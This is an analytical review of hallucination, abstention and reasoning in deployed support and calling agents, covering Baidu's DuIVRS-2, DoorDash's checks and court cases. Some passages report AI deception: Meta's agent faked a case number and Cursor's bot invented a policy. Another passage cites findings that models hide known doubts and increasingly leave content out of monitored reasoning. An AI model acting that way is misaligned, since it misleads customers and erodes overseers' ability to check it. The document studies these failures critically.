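Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment directly on the leading models of late 2026. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) synthesizes *The Reasoning Trap* and two related findings to argue for better abstention, but it doesn't replicate the experiments. The nearest thing to a newer test is *AgentAbstain*, by Liu and colleagues, which includes tasks that the available tools cannot complete. An agent fails such a task if it uses a workaround and presents the job as done. The low scores on this benchmark show that agents still have trouble declining tasks, but not how much their reasoning contributes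 to the problem.

### A thinking step in customer service tasks

In March 2025, Anthropic published favourable results for the "think" tool, which lets an agent reason between its actions. The tool accepts a piece of text and adds it to a log that the customer doesn't see. Willison (2025) points out in *The "think" tool* that it does nothing else. Using it lets the model stop and reason after it has read a tool result, which it can't do when it reasons only at the start of a task.

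On τ-bench's retail tasks, the tool raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first-attempt success from 78.3% to 81.2%. On the airline tasks, which have more complicated rules, success rose from 37.0% to 57.0%, but only when the prompt included examples of how to reason about customers' requests. Without those examples, the tool did about as well as Claude's built-in reasoning (extended thinking), and both fell well short of 57%. Anthropic did not report a run with the examples but without the tool, so the examples might account for much of the gain. The advantage held when the agent had to succeed on every one of up to five attempts. Anthropic found no benefit for single tool calls or simple instructions.

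Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, tried a similar tool on five other models and made them use it before every step. They ran each task three times with a simulated customer. The table shows how the forced step changed first-attempt success, in percentage points:

| Model | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline | Phone tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.3 | −8.0 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −7.8 | +8.0 | −1.5 |
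| GPT-5 | −5.2 | −8.7 | +3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −7.5 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.9 | −4.7 | −1.0 |

Success fell in ten of the fifteen pairs, and the average change across all fifteen was a drop of 2.1 points. Several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the airline figures are the least reliable because nearly half of the original airline tasks contained errors. The retail results are more consistent. With GPT-5 as a stronger simulated customer, the forced step still lowered GPT-4o's success from 56.2% to 51.3%.

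Li, Oh and colleagues attribute the losses to information the agents left out of their messages. In one retail task, a customer wants to cancel a garden hose that is part of a larger pending order. The agent without the tool tells her that it can only cancel the whole order, and she decides to keep the order. The agent with the tool privately plans which details to confirm, then asks why she wants to cancel. She gives a reason and agrees to the cancellation without knowing that it applies to the whole order.

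The second agent's omission in that exchange can lead to a hallucination, because the customer now believes something that the agent's sources contradict. The omission is not itself a hallucination, since the agent states nothing false.

To test the explanation, they took 214 failed runs with forced thinking, rewrote the agent's last message before the customer's decision, and let the conversation continue. They then counted how often the agent's first change to the database, previously wrong, became right:

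| Added to the message | First change corrected | Whole task recovered |
|---|---|---|
| More words, no new information | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| The agent's own private reasoning | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| Facts from a successful run without thinking | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Reasoning from a successful run with thinking | 16.4% | 25.6% |

Supplying the right facts corrected roughly twice as many failures as padding did, so missing information does matter. But it fixed only a minority of the failures, and the whole task recovered hardly more often than with padding. The result for private reasoning complicates the paper's title, because revealing the agents' reasoning should have helped more if they had worked out the necessary facts and merely kept them to themselves. In the garden hose case, the agent had the rule about whole orders in its instructions, but its printed thought doesn't mention the rule, and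 its message doesn't seem to either.

The repair was one extra instruction at the end of the system prompt. It told the agent to interact actively with the user and "disclose as much information as possible" about the state of the database and any changes to it. The combined success rates for retail and airline were:

| Model | No think tool | Forced thinking | Forced thinking, new instruction | No think tool, new instruction |
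|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.8% | 52.3% | 57.6% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 64.6% | 59.2% | 62.6% | 64.8% |

The instruction brought GPT-4o almost back to the level it had reached without the tool, and brought DeepSeek part of the way back. Both models still did best with the instruction and no forced thinking. Operators should be careful about telling an agent to disclose as much as possible, since a longer message has more room for unsupported statements. τ-bench would miss most of these statements because it grades mainly by checking the database.

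These results don't really contradict Anthropic's. Claude could decide when to use the tool, and its large gain came with worked examples of what to think about, whereas Li, Oh and colleagues forced a step before every action and left its content mostly open. They also tried two more specific versions of the tool. GPT-4o did better with the one focused on what the user needs to know, and DeepSeek did better with the one focused on the next action. In a later note, Anthropic recommends extended thinking over the separate tool in most cases, because extended thinking has improved.

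### Written reasoning as a record

A company might read an agent's written reasoning to find out why it promised a refund. Karov and colleagues list this among the advantages of their method, since a designer can see which question the agent answered wrongly. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what actually determined the reply.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution without telling the user. A company could search the reasoning for doubt and hand those conversations to a person, but this would also produce false alarms. When Kirichenko and colleagues' judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, it counted more responses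 to answerable questions as abstentions, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise itself.

A model may decide whether to refuse a request before it starts reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open reasoning models on harmful and harmless requests. A simple classifier could predict fairly well whether a model would eventually refuse, using only the model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning (an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance). After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. The model often appeared to reverse its decision in the text, but in about 74% of those cases the outcome was already practically fixed.

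Ri and colleagues acknowledge that some requests are so obvious that an early decision is no fault. Their requests also concerned safety, whereas an agent that has to look up a booking can't know the result before the lookup. But when an agent is deciding whether to refuse, these findings are a reason not to assume that its written reasoning caused the decision.

Newer models may show even less of their reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with 6-minute problems for the best earlier model. It also reports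 that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

A customer service agent can be required to name the tool result that contains a fact it states, such as Prezzo's address. A program can then check whether the address is in that result, without relying on the model to report its reasoning sincerely. The check shows whether the agent had grounds for the address, which is the question in most disputes with a customer, though it can't show why the agent mentioned it.

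### What reconciles the results

Reasoning tends to help when an agent can solve a task by combining facts it already has or can look up, as in the banking tasks, the airline rules and most of Parlant's scenarios. In Yin and colleagues' tests and the unanswerable part of *AbstentionBench*, the necessary fact is not available, and further reasoning cannot supply it. Because a live service receives both kinds of request, often in the same conversation, a benchmark made up only of solvable tasks will make reasoning look safer than it is.

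Structure matters because free-form reasoning may skip the question that would have prevented the error. The agent in the garden hose case reasoned about which details to confirm, but not about what the customer didn't know. A fixed question about the limits on a cancellation would have made that omission less likely. Work on tool use also suggests that structure helps. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) finds that agents seldom stop using a source even after judging it useless, and cites a study in which making the judgement explicit narrowed a similar gap between judgement and action when agents decided whether to call a tool.

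A question in a reasoning schema helps only if the agent is allowed to act on an honest answer. Parlant's schema includes a question about whether to tell the customer that the agent can't help. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the prompt for the irrelevant tool explained how to call functions and present a final answer, but gave no format for declining. Kirichenko and colleagues used a system prompt that encouraged abstention, and their reasoning models abstained more with it. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) finds that when a search tool refuses a query, the wording of the refusal determines whether the agent abstains.

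None of these experiments varies the task, the structure and the option to decline separately, so their relative importance is unknown. An operator can run a small version of such an experiment on its own conversations by taking requests the agent can fulfil and removing one necessary fact, such as the time of a booking, from half of them. If reasoning raises success on the complete requests but makes the agent ask less often about the incomplete ones, average accuracy will hide the problem. The first remedy to try would be having the agent answer a fixed question about what is missing, with "ask the customer" among the permitted answers.

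## A field trial at Baidu Maps of an agent that picks its replies from a menu

Baidu Maps has tested menu selection and chain of thought together on live telephone calls. Its agent, DuIVRS-2, rings shops and restaurants to check the details shown on the map, such as names, addresses and opening hours. In a two-month trial it obtained a detail for 83.9% of the questions it asked, compared with 79.9% for Baidu's older system and 89.6% for human callers. Zhang and colleagues also report a hallucination rate of 0%, but for this agent they counted only outputs that were not on the menu. The older system could not have produced any of those either, so the rate does not show an improvement over it.

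### The older system and its call logs

*DuIVRS* (Huang, Wang and Wang, 2022) describes the older system, which went into service in December 2018 and had made 140 million calls by the end of 2021. It turned the owner's speech into text, classified what the owner meant, and followed a decision tree to the next question. All its questions came from templates and were closed by design. To find out a shop's hours, for example, the system asked when the shop opened and then, separately, when it closed. Most answers were therefore a "yes", a "no" or a time, which made them easy to interpret.

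The system still failed on about one question in five. Huang and colleagues examined 200 failures and traced 38% to misunderstanding, 8.5% to speech recognition and another 8.5% to owners who disliked the machine-sounding voice. In most of the other cases, the owner didn't know the answer or had no time. In the largest single group, 64 of the 200, the owner said something the system had no category for or failed to recognise, so the system did not respond and the owner hung up. A language model seems most likely to help with these calls.

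For DuIVRS-2, Zhang and colleagues turned the old templates and years of owners' replies into a finite state machine. The logs were too unbalanced to train on directly, because a model would learn the common replies and fail on the rare ones. Most owners say "yes", "correct" or "no", and very few say they are only an employee and the boss handles such things, or ask how they could be answering the phone if the shop were closed.

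The researchers therefore drew new training dialogues from the finite state machine. They grouped all the valid paths through it by length and sampled equally from each group, so that long calls were as common as short ones. At each step, they sampled equally from the different replies owners had given at that point. If 900 out of 1,000 owners said "yes" and the other 100 each said something different, "yes" would make up 90% of the log but only about 1% of the rebalanced data.

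### How the agent chooses a reply

At each turn, the model receives the shop's name and address, the conversation so far and a menu of replies that the finite state machine permits. The prompt tells it to analyse the owner's last reply and then pick an option. Zhang and colleagues print the prompt for a call to a cake shop whose owner has just confirmed the name and asked who is calling. The menu's nine options, lettered A to I, include asking for the name again, asking whether the address is still right, explaining that the agent is an automatic assistant, and saying goodbye.

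The model writes one sentence of reasoning, which says that the owner confirmed the shop's name and asked who was calling. It then writes the letter E. Option E answers the owner's question by introducing the caller as Baidu Maps, then continues the call by asking whether the shop is still operating. The owner hears only the text of option E.

This menu has no "none of these" option and no way to hand the call to a person. The closest options are to apologize for not having heard and repeat the question, or to say a polite goodbye. These are probably enough for this kind of call, since Baidu can call again.

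Another example in the paper follows a whole call to a restaurant. The agent starts in the state for checking the name and asks whether it has reached ABC Restaurant. The owner says yes and asks how they can help. This confirmation moves the call to the state for business status, where the agent asks whether the restaurant is open now. The owner replies that it is closed for maintenance from July 20 to August 10. In this simplified map, "closed" leads straight to the final state, so the agent thanks the owner and says goodbye. If the restaurant had been open, the agent would have asked about its brand next.

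The menu limits what the agent can say to the owner, but it doesn't prevent errors on the map. If the model took "closed until August 10" to mean that the restaurant had closed for good, the agent would say the same polite goodbye, and Baidu might tell its users that it no longer exists. Zhang and colleagues do not describe how DuIVRS-2 turns an owner's words into a map entry.

If the model returns a reply that is not on the menu, a program discards it and repeats the last valid reply, up to three times. If the model still gives no valid option, the program goes back to the original question. Hearing a question again is annoying, but it doesn't give the owner false information. Zhang and colleagues mention "constrained decoding" in one place, but that would prevent off-menu replies and make this fallback unnecessary.

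### Two model judges and human reviewers

The model that talks to owners, ERNIE-Bot-tiny, has fewer than 2 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues chose a small model because they wanted each reply within about 200 milliseconds, so that owners would not hang up. The old logs contained the older system's mistakes, such as misheard words, and a model trained on them would learn those mistakes too. So after the initial training on 5,000 dialogues, the researchers ran several rounds in which the agent produced new replies, two larger models judged them, and the agent trained on the replies that passed.

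One judge is ERNIE-Bot-turbo, a larger model trained on the same calls. It gives each output a confidence score of

$$c = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{gen}} + \alpha\,P_{\text{disc}}, \qquad P_{\text{gen}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the judge would generate the $i$-th of the output's $n$ tokens, and $P_{\text{disc}}$ is the probability it assigns to "true" when asked if the output is correct. For a three-token output with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, $P_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.74. If $P_{\text{disc}}$ is 0.95 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the value that worked best, the score is about 0.76.

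With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the score mostly measures how closely the small model agrees with a larger one trained on the same data, so a mistake that both have learned gets a high score. The other judge, ERNIE 4.0, is a general-purpose model that was not trained on these calls and scores replies against written criteria. A reply goes into the training set automatically when both judges are confident, and a person decides when they disagree.

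Two of the examples show why the agent needs both judges. In one, the agent asked an owner to confirm the shop's name, and the owner said it was no longer there. The small model inferred that the shop had changed its name and chose to say goodbye. ERNIE-Bot-turbo approved this with a confidence of 0.99, but ERNIE 4.0 rejected it because the owner had said nothing about a new name. In the other, the speech recogniser produced a meaningless phrase about recruiting merchants, which sounds like "open as usual" in some Chinese accents. The agent interpreted it correctly. ERNIE 4.0 rejected that interpretation, but ERNIE-Bot-turbo accepted it because it had learned to recognise such errors from the calls.

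The researchers also used people's corrections to train ERNIE-Bot-turbo further and to revise ERNIE 4.0's criteria. At first, for example, ERNIE 4.0 did not recognise "No no, it's over" as a wish to end the call. They added that wish to its criteria, and later added indirect hints. The share of replies that needed a person fell steadily over five rounds, and the agent's accuracy levelled off after three or four. The researchers put the total cost of training below ¥10,000, counting mainly electricity and fees for ERNIE 4.0.

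### Accuracy on single replies

Before the trial, annotators judged single replies on three sets of examples from the older system's logs. The first kept owners' replies in their natural proportions, the second gave each different reply equal weight, and the third contained long or complicated replies. The table shows the share of the agent's replies that annotators judged correct:

| System | Natural mix | Equal weight | Long or complicated | Average |
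|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuIVRS-2, full system | 81.62% | 73.70% | 76.22% | 77.18% |
| GPT-4o | 72.11% | 64.81% | 63.13% | 66.68% |
| Older system | 72.20% | 62.99% | 69.05% | 68.08% |
| DuIVRS-2 before the training rounds | 76.68% | 67.40% | 60.98% | 68.35% |
| The same, without rebalanced data | 76.52% | 62.36% | 54.12% | 64.33% |
| The same, writing its own replies | 69.18% | 60.33% | 52.90% | 60.80% |
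| The same, choosing without reasoning | 44.25% | 44.41% | 28.35% | 39.00% |

Before the training rounds with the two judges, the new agent did no better on average than the older system and clearly worse on long replies. Those rounds added almost 9 points on average and 15 on long replies. Rebalancing the data helped with unusual replies but made no real difference to ordinary ones. A version built from Qwen models, with GPT-4o as the general-purpose judge, averaged 77.03%, so the method does not depend on Baidu's own models.

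The menu without reasoning did far worse than free writing. A small model may struggle to pick the right arbitrary letter in one step, whereas a model that writes a sentence can work out part of its answer along the way. Reasoning added 29 points to the menu version, a much larger gain than most in the reasoning experiments, but the model is also much smaller than most of those tested there.

These results can't separate the effect of the menu from that of the reasoning, because the researchers tested only three of the four combinations:

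| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Writes its own replies | 60.80% | Not tested |
| Chooses from a menu | 39.00% | 68.35% |

A model that reasoned and then wrote its own reply might have scored above or below 68.35%. If it had scored higher, that would suggest the menu gives Baidu control over the agent's wording but reduces accuracy.

GPT-4o was not trained on these calls, so its score is weak evidence of how well a large model could do the job. The project began in 2023, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models are much stronger. A current model might well match DuIVRS-2 without special training, although it would also have to answer in a fraction of a second.

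### What a hallucination rate of 0% means here

Annotators also checked three versions of the agent for hallucinations. The rate was 0% for DuIVRS-2, 1.30% for the version that wrote its own replies and 2.08% for the version that chose from the menu without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues define a hallucination as a question that contradicts the conversation or is not on the menu, but for the two versions that used the menu, they counted only outputs that were not on it. For the version that wrote its own replies, they counted replies that did not follow from the conversation or contained invented details.

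An agent that picked the wrong option on every turn would score 0% for hallucination under the rule for menus. The small model's claim that a shop had changed its name would not count either, because the goodbye that followed was a permitted reply. That claim is a hallucination under the general definition for agents if the map records it as fact, since nothing the owner said supports it.

The two printed examples of hallucination are much less serious. In one, the free-writing version was supposed to confirm a shop's name and hours but instead asked about parking, which didn't state anything false. In the other, a menu offered options A to C and the model answered "D", an error that a program can easily detect.

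Even the full system got 18% of replies wrong on the natural mix and 23% on average. If practically all of its outputs came from the menu, almost all of these errors were selection errors. Annotators judged the reasoning as well as the reply, so in some cases the agent may have picked a suitable option for a bad reason. The menu therefore limited the effect of the agent's misunderstandings to an unsuitable question or an early goodbye, but did not prevent the misunderstandings themselves.

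The comparison between versions is also uneven, because DuIVRS-2 seems to have gone through the extra training rounds and the two other versions did not. The researchers credit reasoning for the drop in hallucination rate from 2.08% to zero, but some of the drop may come from the additional training. They report no hallucination rate for the version with a menu and reasoning but no extra rounds, which would have shown how much each contributed.

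They also don't say how many outputs the annotators checked. If the number was the same for all three versions, the smallest that gives both 1.30% and 2.08% is 384, with five hallucinations in one version and eight in the other. That difference could easily be chance. Zero hallucinations in 384 outputs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%. The real sample may have been larger.

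This rate hardly matters in live calls, because the fallback stops any output that is not on the menu. The owner hears only sentences that people have approved, with the shop's name and address filled in. The older system's templates also guaranteed that no sentence was invented. The language model improved the agent's understanding of owners, and the menu let Baidu adopt the model without giving up control of the wording.

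### The two-month trial

Zhang and colleagues say they divided calls at random among human callers, the older system and the new agent, DuIVRS-2. The new agent made about 3,000 calls a day, all within a single hour, or roughly 180,000 over two months.

| Measure | People | Older system | DuIVRS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 89.6% | 79.9% | 83.9% |
| Cost per call | ¥1.5 | Under ¥0.2 | Under ¥0.2 |
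| Reaction time | 500 ms | 15 ms | 130 ms |

The new agent closed about two fifths of the gap between the older system and people. Its 130-millisecond response time seems to cover only the model, not speech recognition or speech synthesis. Even so, the trial shows that a small model can reason briefly before every reply without keeping the owner waiting.

The abstract gives a much larger scale, saying that DuIVRS-2 "processed 0.4 million calls daily" during its two months in production, but the body of the paper gives 0.4 million as the number of calls the system *can* handle in a day. That capacity is plausible, because eight graphics processors at 61.5 replies a second each could produce nearly 1.8 million replies an hour. But the success rate comes from the trial, which used less than 1% of that daily capacity.

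"Task success" is the number of details obtained divided by the number of questions asked, not the share of successful calls. Huang and colleagues work through a call in which the older system confirmed a cake shop's name and found out that it was open, when it opened and when it closed. The system asked for the closing time twice because the owner had to check it and asked the caller to wait. It obtained all four details but scored only 80% because it had asked five questions.

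This formula penalises an agent for checking what it has heard, much as accuracy scores penalise a model for saying "I don't know". In one live call, an owner who was asked whether the business was open replied with another question. The older system treated the shop as closed and asked when it would reopen. DuIVRS-2 correctly treated it as open and went on to the address. When the researchers gave the same exchange to ERNIE 4.0, it asked the owner to confirm. A wrong guess by DuIVRS-2 would not necessarily have lowered its score, because the score counts details obtained and the paper reports no check of whether they were correct. In 2022, Huang and colleagues did check the older system, by having call-centre workers listen to recordings of 1,000 answers, and found that it had recorded 99.2% of them correctly. A similar check of DuIVRS-2 would be the best available measure of hallucination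 in this service, since it would catch the invented change of name.

The figures of 79.9% for the older system and 89.6% for people match those Huang and colleagues published in 2022, so the newer table probably reuses them. If so, the 4-point gain compares calls made years apart, possibly to different kinds of business and at different times of day. With so many calls, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but a difference in who answered the phone might.

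Simplifying the agent's questions in 2019 helped three times as much as switching to a language model did later. In tests that gave each new version of the older system 5% of the calls, the simpler questions added 12.1 points to task success, better speech recognition and synthesis added 5.3 in 2020, and answering owners' own questions added 11.1 in 2021. Later gains are harder to achieve, though, because some owners won't answer anyone.

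The evidence suggests that a small language model can run live calls quickly and cheaply when it reasons briefly and picks every reply from a menu of approved sentences. It probably also gets more answers than the older system did. The trial did not measure how often the agent misunderstood an owner or put something false on the map.

### Why these calls suit a menu

Baidu's agent decides whom to call and what to talk about, so it needs few replies. By 2022 the older system could ask about 14 types of detail, each with its own short series of questions. An agent that answers customers' calls must handle whatever they bring up, so the right reply is more likely to be missing from its menu.

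The agent also mostly asks questions, and the person it calls already knows the answers. Huang and colleagues tested this by putting wrong names and addresses into the older system's questions. In 500 exchanges, no owner accepted the false detail; 64% said no, and the rest asked the caller to repeat or clarify. A customer waiting for a refund, by contrast, can't easily check what the agent says.

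Mistakes during the call also do little harm. An unsuitable question wastes a few seconds, and ending the call too early leaves the map unchanged. The agent doesn't move money or cancel bookings. The main risk is a wrong entry on the map, which affects people who were not on the call.

### Other trials of approved replies

Before the current generation of agents, Amazon tried a similar design on customers who contacted it about returns. In *Deploying a Retrieval based Response Model for Task Oriented Dialogues*, Poddar, Szarvas and colleagues (2022) took frequent sentences from past conversations as approved replies and trained a model to rank them. Some replies are tied to an action and a condition. Choosing "I have issued a refund to your credit card", for example, triggers the refund, and a program removes that reply from the list if the order doesn't qualify. The agent therefore can't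 announce a refund without at least requesting one. Baidu's agent doesn't need to link replies to actions in this way, but an agent that handles bookings or payments does.

For customers who wanted to start a return, the first live version of Amazon's bot resolved 48.3% of contacts and a later one 55.3%. A contact counted as resolved if the customer did not come back about it within 24 hours, so the figures include customers who gave up. Before the launch, Poddar and colleagues had human staff handle such contacts using only the approved replies, and the staff resolved about 56%. The menu was therefore the main limit, because even a person who understood the customer often had no suitable reply to choose. For questions about the status of a return or refund, which are more open-ended, staff resolved only 46%, and Amazon did not launch the bot for them.

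*Explicit and Implicit Semantic Ranking Framework* (2023) describes a Microsoft tool that suggests a reply to support staff from a menu of about 200 approved ones, or abstains if none fits. Staff make the final choice, so they can catch a bad suggestion before the customer sees it. In a live comparison, staff with the tool wrote their messages 38.7% faster.

Staying close to approved wording is not enough to make an agent useful. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), researchers trained a customer support agent to follow the structure of model answers more closely. It did, but the share of conversations it could handle without a person did not rise.

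ByteDance has had success with a model that writes its replies freely. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which phones users of the Douyin app with offers of loans and coupons. In a 14-day trial, the people it reached were 30% more likely to take up an offer than those reached by a scripted system. The model was trained to reason about customers' credit limits and interest rates, but it does not write out any reasoning during a call. Its average response time was 1.71 seconds, compared with 5.69 seconds for a version that wrote out its reasoning. It achieved about 60% of the extra sales that human callers did.

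ByteDance and Baidu both got better results when they replaced a fixed script with a language model, which wrote its replies freely at ByteDance and picked them from a menu at Baidu. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on live calls with the same model. Sales would be a poor measure for this comparison, since an agent that promises a lower interest rate than the customer will get may well sell more loans.

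## Public failures and company reports from other deployed agents

Few companies publish trials like those at Baidu, Amazon and ByteDance, so the evidence on most other deployed agents comes from failures that customers made public and companies' accounts of their own systems. A well-documented failure shows what an agent told a customer and the consequences, but not how often such failures happen. Companies could work this out because they have all the conversations, but they rarely tell outsiders exactly what they counted.

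### Air Canada's advice on bereavement fares

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, though the chatbot involved may not have used a language model. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the decision, the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", but it also linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied within a week and was refused. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

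Air Canada never told the tribunal how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline later said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Both facts are consistent with a stored reply that someone at the airline had written wrongly or forgotten to change. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* nevertheless presents the case as a system's failure to recognise the limits of its knowledge.

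If the reply was stored, menu selection would have reproduced it word for word. The safeguard that fits this case is to keep the chatbot's answers and the policy page in one place, or to compare them whenever either changes.

### Invented rules, prices and case numbers

The Cursor case is a clearer example of an agent inventing a rule. In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a programming assistant, found that switching computers logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", an AI agent. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. Cursor had no such rule. The claim spread on Reddit and Hacker News before a co-founder, Michael Truell, wrote on Reddit that it was an incorrect response from a support bot.

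Sam invented a rule to explain real logouts, the reverse of the banking agent, which invented technical errors to explain a block. A program could have caught this by withholding any statement of company policy that had no matching passage in the policy document. The agent would also have needed an honest reply to send instead, such as saying that it didn't know the cause and was passing the question to an engineer.

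In June 2026, a BMW dealership in Toronto had to decide whether to honour a price offered by its chatbot, Quinn. Zach Giacomelli, who didn't know that Quinn was a chatbot, wanted to sell his car back to the dealership, and Quinn offered him C$27,162.79 by text message. The Autopian reports, from messages Giacomelli shared with the broadcaster CBC, that Quinn also called his counteroffer of C$28,000 reasonable and suggested that he come in that afternoon to settle. A salesperson then rang to withdraw the offer.

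The figure was exactly what Giacomelli still owed on the car. According to The Drive, the sales manager told CBC that the chatbot had mistaken the debt for the price the dealership would pay, after a miscommunication by an employee. The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC contacted it. Checking only that the number appeared somewhere in the agent's sources would not have caught the error. To catch it, the software would have to accept a purchase price only from the field that holds the dealer's valuation. If the employee had put the wrong number in that field, this check would have failed too, and only requiring a salesperson's approval before the offer went out would have helped.

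Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, describes a false report of a completed action. Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes videos about the outdoors, spent days asking Meta's support agent to change the name on his Facebook page. The agent said it was passing the request to a person and gave him a case number. When he asked whether it had misled him, it replied, "I generated a fake case ID to play along". This case is less certain than the other two because the admission answered a leading question and the agent may have invented the motive it gave. Either way, a simple safeguard is to let the agent give out a case number only if the ticketing tool has just returned it.

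Mitchell's other example, from July 2026, is probably not a hallucination. The toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer a new subscription price of $69.50 for 24 rolls, a typo for 48. The customer queried the price, the company's agent confirmed it, and the company shut the agent down. The agent reported its source faithfully if it had only the email, but if it could also see the correct price, it should have noticed the discrepancy.

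### Legal responsibility for an agent's statements

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything there.

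Moffatt still had to prove the five elements of negligent misrepresentation: the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, the customer reasonably relied on it, and the customer lost money as a result. Air Canada's best argument was that Moffatt could have reached the correct policy with one click. The Civil Resolution Tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other.

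The standard in that case was reasonable care, which does not require perfect accuracy. A company that could show how it tests its agent, and how rarely the agent is wrong, would have a better defence than Air Canada, which offered no evidence on either point. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not supply them, so the tribunal never decided whether such terms could protect an airline. Business Law Today adds that a tribunal, not a court, decided the case.

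A German court has since gone further. Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company, had a chatbot on its website to answer questions and schedule appointments. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the chatbot described the two managing directors as "specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery", a title neither doctor held. A consumer association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop. According to the law firm Härting, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, so a misleading answer is itself a breach of competition law. The association sought an order, not damages, so the case did not depend on patients' losses.

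According to the judgment, which the claimant Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, Aesthetify's website had never described the directors as specialists. But at some point it had advertised that other doctors, some of them former employees, held a specialist qualification, so the chatbot may have attached a real qualification to the wrong people. Fixed text for the doctors' titles would have prevented this.

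The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the Hamm ruling and one other case as early signs that judges will hold chatbot statements to the same standard as static content. The trend seems clear, but little precedent supports it yet. The Hamm judgment was not final as of June 2026, and CMS's *Germany* (2026) notes that the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

### How DoorDash checks replies before sending them

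DoorDash, a delivery company, has published more than most operators about hallucination in its support agents. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent for the company's couriers. The agent summarizes the problem from the conversation, searches for similar past cases, and adds the help articles that resolved them to the model's prompt. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model still sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, often because its training data contained outdated claims about DoorDash from public forums.

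DoorDash therefore added two checks between the model and the courier. The first measures how similar in meaning the reply is to passages of the articles. If the reply is close enough, the system sends it. Otherwise, a second language model uses the articles and the conversation to check whether the reply is grounded, coherent and within company policy. If the reply fails, the system can try again or hand the courier to a person. DoorDash had first tried using only a more sophisticated check, but it was too slow and expensive.

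The first check has an obvious weakness, because two similar sentences can make different claims. "You can apply after you have travelled" and "you cannot apply after you have travelled" are nearly identical. So are the claims that a clinic's employees are specialists and that its directors are specialists. Mistakes like those at Air Canada and Aesthetify could therefore pass the first check and never reach the second.

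Jia and colleagues report that the checks reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. They count a reply as a hallucination if it is unrelated, or only partly related, to the help articles. They don't give the rate before or after, the number of replies judged, or who judged them. At 5,000 replies a day, a 90% reduction leaves 50 hallucinations if the starting rate was 10%, but only two or three if it was 0.5%. The post also omits how many replies the checks blocked, so the loss of coverage is unknown.

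*A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes one of DoorDash's largest changes to its support agents to date. DoorDash made the change because the agents were misreading fields and suggesting policies that didn't exist. The team suspected that the raw records of tool calls were distracting the model, so they added a layer that condenses those records into a structured summary called the case state. The model writes its reply from that summary.

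They tested dozens of versions of the summary on simulated customers based on old transcripts, and a language model judged each conversation. The best version reduced hallucinations in simulation by 90%. They write that this result "carried over into production", where the company checks changes with a live comparison and the same automatic judge.

This is closer to a live measurement than the 2024 figure, but it's still hard to interpret. The test conversations came from known failures, so the 90% describes improvement on cases the old system handled badly. The post also defines hallucination in two different ways. One definition covers claims to capabilities the agent lacks and facts that the tool results don't support. The other covers mistakes that take the agent outside policy, which could include a breach where the agent invented nothing.

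Warne and colleagues argue that a model can check one narrow point more reliably than it can run a whole support conversation, and they adjust each judge model until it agrees well enough with people. This is sensible, but agreement on a sample full of failures doesn't guarantee accuracy in live service. Suppose a judge catches 90% of conversations with hallucinations and wrongly flags 2% of those without any. If half the conversations in the sample contain a hallucination, about 98% of the judge's flags are right. If only 1% do, as might happen in live service, about 31% of its flags are right, and it flags 2.9% of all conversations. If the company then cut the true rate by 90%, the flagged share would fall only to 2.1%.

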